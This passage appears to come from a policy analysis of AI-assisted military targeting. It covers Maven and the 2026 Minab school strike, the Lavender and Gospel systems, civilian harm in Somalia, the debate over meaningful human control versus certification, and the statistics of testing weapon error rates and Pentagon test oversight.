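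Errors can also grow faster than the number of recommendations. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, the careful reviewer let 40 wrong ones through. Suppose that with 5,000 recommendations she works like the hasty reviewer and rejects only a tenth of the wrong ones. She then lets 450 through, about eleven times as many errors from five times the volume. To keep the number at 40, the software's error rate would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.9 percent. To keep only the wrong share of her approvals steady, it would have to fall to about 5 percent. Better software can make up for hurried review, but how much better it has to be depends on whether a commander counts errors per strike or in total.

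### How a target passes through Maven

American forces now do much of this work in Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using computer vision to search drone video. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that Google was the first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests over its role, and that Palantir replaced it.

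Maven first collects satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and written intelligence. Computer vision marks objects in the images, and large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents. Staff see the results in a single program, which can also suggest targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and that the software helps them rank targets and calculate the munitions and fuel needed. The target list then goes to later stages of review, where lawyers and commanders have traditionally examined it before a crew launches a weapon.

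The first steps aren't always needed for a fixed target such as a naval base. Albergotti reports that AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, while fixed ones usually come from a list that analysts have compiled over decades. Maven may therefore start from an old record rather than a new detection, and that record may have no confidence score.

The claim that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. She compared the corps' small targeting team with the cell of about 2,000 people that supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting the dismissal of a target as a decision. At that rate, each of 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision. The study compares output and doesn't show whether the 20 made as few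 mistakes as the 2,000.

The daily totals in the calculation above come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. "Processing" could mean anything from opening a file on a possible target to preparing a complete plan, but it does not mean attacking the target.

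Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one person's experience, and nobody has reported how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. He may have been right to trust the software, but if he accepted every target, his review caught none of its mistakes.

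On the first day of the war with Iran, Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets, according to The Decoder. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Neither report gives the number of rejected suggestions, so the similar totals do not show that commanders struck whatever the software suggested. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not itself create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, which is a less direct role than The Decoder's wording implies.

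### The school in Minab

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. KEYT reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

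The American military investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late October. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), ordered the full investigation, which began in March. His command received the findings in April, and in May he said the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. Outsiders know of the findings only through officials who spoke anonymously.

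In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Press accounts differ on which crime the mission identified. EconoTimes quotes it as naming an attack on a civilian object, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also covers a second strike, quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks.

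The data is much less disputed. The school stood on land that had belonged to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

| When | What changed, or who noticed |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall appears between the school and the naval compound |
| 2015 to 2016 | The site gets separate entrances |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
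| 2018 | Satellite images show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst records the changes in a system not connected to the main database |
| February 2026 | The main database still lists an IRGC facility |

An Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times dated the wall, and a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the entrances and play area. The rest comes from the Los Angeles Times. The school also had its own website, so a web search might have found it.

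NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But the walls and the football pitch were already there in 2019, seven years before the strike. The image may have been older than reported, or too coarse. Or it may have shown the school, but staff did not recognize it because they were looking for a naval base. A newer picture would solve the first two problems but not the third.

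### Whether AI caused the strike

The officials who described the investigation named several causes besides the old record. The White House wanted an overwhelming first assault, which cut the time for finalising targets. Maven did in several minutes much of the work on target lists that staff had spent hours on in earlier conflicts. Some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why those personnel expected this.

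Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If the company and the officials are both right, the staff had left a check to a machine that was not designed to do it. Every framework for task allocation assumes that somebody has listed the tasks. Here, nobody seems to have been responsible for checking whether a record was out of date, although each person in the chain could reasonably think someone else was doing it.

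Staff who might have raised questions were also missing. After a 2021 drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties across the previous year's strikes, but the Los Angeles Times found it unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about the Minab strike.

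Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed human analysts, not AI. They thought software could have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images or searching the web. Reviewers normally look over fixed targets 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice something odd, they can have computer vision compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. Putting the human review first looks wrong, because a reviewer who sees only one image, with a label that fits it, has no reason to ask for the comparison. Software could first compare images of every site, then send the sites that have changed to a person.

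No published evidence shows that AI caused the Minab school strike. The false classification was years old by 2026, and The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the available reports do not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Reviewers without such software approved the wrong building in Belgrade in 1999. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Centcom, has said he believes a person made the final decision, though this was his own assessment.

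It is plausible but unproven that AI contributed by removing the hours in which someone might have looked at the file. The Pentagon could help settle this by publishing how many people opened the Minab record in the last week, how long each spent on it, and how many of the other thousand sites had records as old. If many sites had such old records, the problem was the database, and any fast process would have turned some of its errors into strikes.

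Someone had once had good reason to give the site its label. The approver needed to know when anyone had last confirmed that label, and a calibrated confidence score would not have helped.

### Lavender and the Gospel

More specific claims about review times come from reporting on Israel's war in Gaza. In *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) and *'Lavender'* (2024), both for +972 Magazine, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham relied mostly on anonymous intelligence sources to describe two systems. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

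The increase in volume is undisputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that its new system produced 100 in a day. He said the army attacked about half of those, so here too, not every recommendation led to a strike.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, about 10 percent of them wrongly. Officers estimated the error rate by manually checking a sample of several hundred marked people. Applied to 37,000 people, it would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. The true figure could be higher. The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, and the result of a check depends on whether the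 checker counts a policeman as a member of Hamas.

One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour days. More troubling than the speed is that officers mainly confirmed that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check catches women marked by mistake but not men. If most of the errors were men, it would have barely lowered the error rate, even if officers had spent ten minutes on each target.

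The Israeli army denied the account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently examine each target under international law and the army's own rules.

A later Washington Post investigation, *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (2024), also describes a fuller review than 20 seconds would allow. It reports that an intelligence analyst vets the software's recommendations and a senior officer adds those that pass to the army's target bank. An Israeli intelligence official told the Post that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation. The army said its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to bystanders.

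These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The 20 seconds referred to reviews of people whom Lavender had marked early in the war, mostly junior militants, while the Post was describing the formal route for recommendations in general. A procedure can require two people to sign even if each spends only 20 seconds on the review. Neither side has published records of how long reviews took or how often officers rejected a target. The rejection rate would be more informative than the review time, because if 10 percent of the marks were wrong and officers rejected far fewer than that, many of the errors must have got through.

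### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars published the first attempt to compare civilian harm before and after an armed force began to use AI in targeting. According to Manson, Maven arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi therefore compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the numbers. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

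| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths came with the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in harm per strike is also uncertain, because the rates of one in seven and one in five represent only about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. The difference between them could easily be due to chance.

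The increase in strikes had other possible causes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these factors. They also complicate the comparison, because the rules loosened nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes about 15 months of strict rules with nine of looser ones. Splitting the data at March 2017 as well would show how much strikes and deaths had already risen before Maven arrived.

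The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can compare their results with those of other strikes. One exception is a set of strikes in Iraq in February 2024, for which Centcom's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. The public record doesn't show whether the software misidentified a target or the student was near a correctly identified one.

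It is also unclear how good the early software was. Manson reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers had first trained the models on drone footage from there. If "accuracy" means the share of real objects that the software found, low accuracy would mainly have caused it to miss targets, not to report false ones.

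Bot Mutiny reports no reply from the Pentagon to the study. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply does not address the Somali figures. For part of the period, the official count was far lower than Airwars's. According to The Intercept (2019), US Africa Command said that a strike in April 2018 had killed no civilians, then admitted a year later that it had killed a woman and a child, which it called its first confirmed case of civilian deaths in Somalia. An official count that starts so low can't be used to show that Maven made strikes safer.

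Shabibi (2026) concludes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, which is a fair reply to claims that it did. But the data could have revealed only a large reduction in harm per strike, and they don't show that Maven increased harm per strike. They do suggest a harm that measures of accuracy leave out. If software helps a force find more targets, civilian deaths can rise even when each strike is as careful as before.

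### The case for speed

The military's case starts from the fact that slow human review also kills civilians. Before the 2021 strike in Kabul, American personnel watched an aid worker's car for about eight hours and still mistook him for a bomber. More time would probably not have saved him, because the watchers read each new stop as a sign of the attack they expected. Cooper says AI helps his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while people still make the final decision on what to attack and when.

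Software also finds things that people miss. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American sensors were pointed at the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor named Barakat, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the detection was correct and useful, and the mistake was in deciding who was in the vehicle, which faster detection does not prevent.

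A better argument is that machines can check targets as well as find them. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Suppose that software compares old and new images of 1,000 fixed sites and finds that 50 have changed. The 20 reviewers could give each of those 50 sites 4.8 hours of review in a single day. This gives the approver more time for doubtful cases, but a site that the software wrongly passes as unchanged would get almost no attention. No one has published how many stale records the new functions miss.

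A staff that uses software to build its target list in minutes instead of hours can also spend the time saved on verification, but a commander has to order this. Before the attack on Iran, the administration wanted a very large first strike, and the faster process helped to deliver more targets. Lawfare argues that AI lets bad data do damage faster and on a larger scale, and that the American military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm but lacks the institutional commitment. The changes at Centcom in 2025 support the second claim.

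Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This problem is partly avoidable for fixed targets, because most of the checking can be done before the war. If each of 1,000 sites takes two hours, 20 reviewers working 12-hour days can check them all in less than nine days, and can repeat the work every few months. The school in Minab had looked like a school for about eight years, so a check before the war could have identified it. A launcher that leaves its shelter during the fighting is harder to check, because nobody can do it in advance and the launcher may be gone in ten minutes. Speed is most valuable against such targets, but a person also has the least chance of catching the software's mistakes with them.

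## Human control during an attack, or certification beforehand

Campaigners and many governments want meaningful human control over every attack. But an officer with ten minutes to decide whether to attack a launcher has to rely on checks that other people made earlier. Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, thinks such control often demands judgments that people make badly under pressure. She would rather have people certify the target and the weapon before the attack.

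### What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" apparently comes from a 2013 policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The law lecturer Masoud Zamani describes its history in *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025; LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems). In the 2013 paper, Article 36 asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, which sounds like a duty for commanders. It also asked the government not to develop systems that could attack without such control, which comes close to defining a banned weapon. One contributor later explained that the phrase meant processes and rules rather than physical control.

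People support human control for different reasons. Some believe that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Others want someone who can catch a mistake or who will answer for it. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users need a functional understanding of the weapon. A more accurate weapon would partly satisfy people who worry about mistakes, but not those who object on grounds of dignity.

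Most definitions of meaningful human control overlap. The *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described how people controlled the weapons of the time. Operators were properly trained, made informed, conscious decisions, and knew enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that an attack was lawful. Engineers had tested the weapon in realistic conditions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews that identified further elements, namely a means of intervening, with enough time to use it, and a system of accountability from design to retirement. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) arranges similar elements in order. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, and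 the awareness and limits together make the weapon's effects predictable.

Testing and training take place long before an attack, so these definitions already include some certification. Cummings mainly disagrees with the demand that someone be able to intervene late.

The usual complaint is that nobody has defined how much information, time or influence makes control meaningful. A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General listed what states thought people should keep, including the power to limit a weapon's targets, area and duration, change its mission and switch it off. It also listed judgment "to the extent required by" the law of armed conflict, but Zamani points out that this doesn't specify the extent. He adds that some munitions can't be called back after launch, although it is fairly easy to establish who launched them. The United States objects that there is no "one-size-fits-all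 level of human judgment", and that a computer might perform some functions better.

Miller (2025), a philosopher, suggests that the confusion arises partly because "meaningful" control can mean either control that works or control that a morally responsible person uses to do the right thing. He also argues that control is a matter of degree. A weapon with a small warhead and a short range, used along a trench line that civilians left long ago, may need less control than one used over a city. That is sensible, but a sliding standard is hard to enforce because each government can decide how much control its own weapons need.

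UN negotiators have moved to another phrase, which Al-Monitor (2026) quotes as "context appropriate human judgment and control". In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) pointed to a draft requirement that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which it saw as implementing the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The report the experts adopted in September dropped all four words, along with references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The experts' report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgment and control. According to a UN transcript, Turkey understands that such wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

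In November the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it would be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Predictability and reliability were among the few requirements in the draft that a test engineer could have measured, so the September text gives little support for certification either.

### Certifying the target and the weapon

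In Technology and Society, Cummings called meaningful human control a possible "red herring" and proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. She doubted that pressing a release button 4,000 miles from the target was meaningful. She also thought that a person asked to watch a weapon until impact, ready to abort, would be likely to make mistakes.

Her proposal has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision maker certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, testing must show that the weapon can identify and engage such a target with better odds than a human, follow the rules of engagement as conditions change, and resist hacking.

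Cummings thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. It can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit within metres of its target. It does this without machine learning, by matching the scene below to a stored map. A weapon for moving or unexpected targets would have to be proven significantly better than people in similar circumstances. In 2019 she judged that none could meet this test, because image classifiers failed even on familiar vehicles in unusual poses, such as a bus on its side. If a weapon did pass, she thought armed forces would be obliged to use it. She also wanted to end the indemnity that protects American manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, so that they would share the burden of proof.

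Officials can count identification errors more easily than they can measure how meaningful someone's control was. But Cummings's proposal also needs a definition. She left the standards to an international process that had yet to begin, and didn't specify how much better than a person a weapon should be or how many trials would prove it.

### The embassy and the helicopters

Cummings used the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawks over Iraq to argue for certification beforehand. Both incidents are awkward cases for that view and for the view that humans should have control during an attack.

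| | Embassy, 1999 | Black Hawks, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person decide to attack? | Yes | Yes |
| Did that person have the right information? | No, the coordinates were wrong | No, a controller knew about the helicopters but the pilots did not |
| Was there time to check? | Days or weeks for planners, very little for the aircrew | Moments |
| Had anyone certified the target beforehand? | In effect yes, wrongly | No |
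| Did the weapon hit what people chose? | Yes | Yes |

The crew over Belgrade could have held fire but had no reason to. Giving them more control would not have helped without a correct map, which the planners had time to find. This supports Cummings's claim that the most meaningful control comes when people approve a fixed target.

However, reviewers had already approved the embassy's coordinates at something like her strategic layer. She accepts that people make mistakes there, but argues that the line of accountability is at least clear. It seems less clear than that, since the CIA supplied the coordinates, the maps were faulty and the review failed. The school in Minab is a harder case for her argument, because the missiles that hit it were Tomahawks, her own example of a weapon good enough to certify, and their accuracy could not make up for an old record. A target certificate would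 therefore need to include the evidence someone checked, the date of that evidence and the approval's expiry date.

The Black Hawk shootdown is harder for supporters of human control to explain, because trained pilots decided to fire and could have held back. Under the CNAS description, supporters can fairly reply that the pilots lacked essential information, so their control was not meaningful. But the description can't help prevent mistakes if people discover only afterward that control was not meaningful. A more useful standard would set out before the patrol what the pilots had to know, so that someone could check whether they had met it. For example, it might have required confirmation from the controllers that no friendly helicopters were in the area.

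Certification would not have been enough either. Nobody can approve a particular helicopter as a target in advance if it appears without warning, so the result would depend on the weapon's ability to recognise it. Software might have told a Black Hawk from an Iraqi Hind better than the pilots did. But a test that used only pictures of helicopters would not have revealed the communication failure on the radar aircraft. Testers would also have to include the people and radio links that supply the weapon with information.

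### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control assumes close supervision of machines with little autonomy. For more capable machines, they propose meaningful human command, a term they adapt from a 2023 paper by Devitt. It rests on mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission and lets subordinates work out how to carry it out. Here the subordinate would be a machine. They point out that an enemy can jam the link a supervisor depends on, and that waiting for a supervisor slows the machine down. Armed forces already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

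In their example, a fictional robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and it deals with this by itself. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to consult the commander but has no signal, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision when the vehicle is already partway round the detour.

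Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is, because stopping could kill the patient. But a weapon that reaches one of its limits and can't contact anyone should usually hold fire. The commander in the story never told the vehicle what to do without a signal, an instruction that would be among the most important in a real order for an armed machine.

The contrast with meaningful human control is also smaller than they suggest. Their own definition of control doesn't require remote steering, and the 2024 UN list included limits on targets, area and duration, which a commander would set in advance.

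Command still requires certification, because Hepworth and colleagues would delegate decisions only within "certified and bounded" limits. They accept that nobody may be able to predict everything the machine does. Testers could still check whether it stays inside a mapped area or stops after an hour, but they would find it much harder to check whether it follows an instruction it has to interpret, such as "avoid unnecessary risk to civilians". Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not defined what it means for a machine to understand such an order, let alone measured that understanding.

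### What a test without errors can prove

The official who approves fielding may receive a report that a system made no errors in 300 trials. This does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance at 5 percent:

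(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were above this bound, a test with no errors would happen less than one time in twenty. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

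| Trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 5,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The last column uses the number of targets that Maven can reportedly process in a day. Even 3,000 trials without an error are compatible with five errors a day at that volume. If testing produces a single error, a bound of 1 percent requires about 470 trials instead of 300.

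In the village example, 90 percent of flags would be right only if the software wrongly flagged no more than 0.2 percent of harmless vehicles. To support a claim that it meets that limit, testers need to run it on about 1,500 harmless vehicles without a false flag. Launchers don't count towards the 1,500, because flagging a launcher is never a false flag. Testers need a separate set of launchers to measure how often the software misses them.

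Live firing can't supply such numbers. Cummings puts the price of a Tomahawk at about $1 million, so 300 shots would cost $300 million. Testers can run thousands of recorded images and simulations, but the bound then applies only to those, and someone has to show separately that they resemble the battlefield.

### When the bound fails

Distribution shift is the most obvious problem. Suppose software makes no errors in the conditions testers covered, but a tenth of real cases involve something they left out, such as snow, and the software gets 30 percent of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then 3 percent, three times the 1 percent bound from 300 error-free trials. An enemy who discovers the weakness can make such cases more common.

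Trials may also be related to one another. A test set of 3,000 images could come from 30 flights, with 100 images from each. Images from one flight share the same light, terrain and often the same vehicles, so the software tends to get them all right or all wrong. A common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of images per flight, and ρ measures how alike the results within a flight are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 images count as about 275 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. If ρ is 1, they count as 30, and the bound is 10 percent. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no errors, because ρ measures how errors cluster. They have to assume a value or collect images from more flights.

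An update creates a different problem, because the earlier trials tested the old model. A supplier who corrects one kind of mistake may introduce another. A new version trained on the test images may pass that test perfectly and do no better on new images. Repeated attempts with fresh images can mislead too. If ten versions each have a true error rate of 1 percent, and each faces 300 new trials, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one makes no errors. The official therefore has to know how many versions failed before one passed. Miller suggests that the unpredictability of a learning weapon may be low if it can't learn during a mission. This restriction would also help testers, because the weapon in the field would be the one they had tested, at least until the next update.

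Sometimes it isn't clear what to test. The UN experts' September 2026 text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "weapons and technological components operating together". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that in a network, which sensor finds a target, which program validates it and which weapon fires may all change with circumstances. Ten sensors, five programs and four weapons can form 200 combinations. A bound of 1 percent on every combination would require 300 clean trials each, or 60,000 in total. Testers could run fewer trials if they had evidence that some combinations behave alike.

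### Better than which human?

Cummings's standard also requires measuring how well people perform. In this made-up test, a crew and two machines each examine 1,000 harmless vehicles and 100 launchers.

| | Harmless vehicles attacked | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human crew | 20 | 10 |
| Machine A | 10 | 8 |
| Machine B | 5 | 40 |

Machine A is better than the crew in both respects. Machine B attacks fewer harmless vehicles but misses four times as many launchers. A weapon that never fired would attack no harmless vehicles and miss all 100 launchers. Compared with the crew, B makes 15 fewer wrong strikes but also 30 fewer right ones, so it is better only if a wrong strike does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. An official needs to see both kinds of error to make that comparison.

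The test has to be large as well as fair. If a crew attacks 2 percent of harmless vehicles and a machine attacks 1 percent, testers must show each of them about 2,300 harmless vehicles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few crews will get through that many trials without getting bored, so the test would measure how they perform when bored. Dividing the trials among many crews would help, and would also show how much crews differ.

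A fair test gives the machine and the crew the same task and the same information. If the machine receives radar, infrared and a list of friendly flights while the crew sees one blurred picture, the machine's better score may only show that more information helps, and the remedy might be to give the crew the list. The fairest comparison for a machine acting alone is often a trained crew using the same software as an adviser, since the machine would replace that arrangement. The worst decisions people have made under stress are a poor baseline because almost any machine would look good against them.

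An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. One crew's mistake usually affects one engagement, but a thousand drones using the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day, so a machine with a lower error rate than human crews could still cause the worst single disaster.

Miller argues, more basically, that a machine can't recognise moral properties such as innocence. It can only follow rules based on physical stand-ins for them, such as firing only at people who carry weapons and wear a certain uniform. A good score would then show only that the stand-ins worked in the test. The people who certify a target can supply the missing judgment when the target is a known building, but much less of it when they approve a search for any vehicle that looks like a launcher. Miller would prohibit weapons with no person supervising them, but might accept some with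 a person on the loop. People supervise fast machines poorly, so accepting those weapons would require test results too.

### Aircraft and medical devices

Civil aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, proving that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish reliability at that level. Manufacturers therefore also have to show how they built the software, tracing the code to written requirements and testing it against them.

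This works badly for a neural network, because engineers can't trace any single one of its millions of parameters to a requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in use, and favours introducing AI gradually. An airliner can also carry an independent conventional system that limits what the model can do. A targeting system could have similar limits on where and when it fires, but no simple backup can check whether a vehicle is a launcher.

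Medical regulators accept much higher error rates, partly because another test can follow. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that detects eye disease in people with diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*, tested it on patients at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with specialists' grading of more detailed images. The software had to exceed preset thresholds of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity, and it reached 87.2 and 90.7 percent. Many other AI devices reach the market by a less demanding route, in which the manufacturer shows substantial equivalence to an existing device.

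Like that trial, weapons testing could set performance targets for both kinds of error, draw new cases from the places where the system will be used, and rely on an independent source of truth. The FDA also has a useful method for updates. A manufacturer can submit a plan that lists the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one, then make them without a new application. Significant changes outside the plan need another review. For a weapon, the plan would have to include new trials against an enemy's latest decoys.

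### Who does the testing

In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests, which put typical crews in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he projected savings of $300 million a year and promised a more lethal and efficient force in his memo.

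A year later, the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. As a result, troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

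New technology may escape this oversight more easily than traditional weapons. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The figures don't show how many of the other 95 or so projects involved AI, or how many were poorly tested.

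DOT&E has listed unmanned systems among the areas where the Pentagon lacks test capability. It has called for more testers with skills in AI and data analysis, and for rigorous checks on the simulations that supplement live tests. GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase, test in repeated rounds and get continual feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's report, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

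More frequent testing would suit software that changes every few months, but each round needs someone who can tell whether 3,000 images amount to 3,000 independent trials or only 30. A military service can test a system thoroughly without outside oversight, but the official who approves fielding must then rely on that service, which wants the system, to report how many versions failed.

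## What law and policy ask of the person who approves an attack

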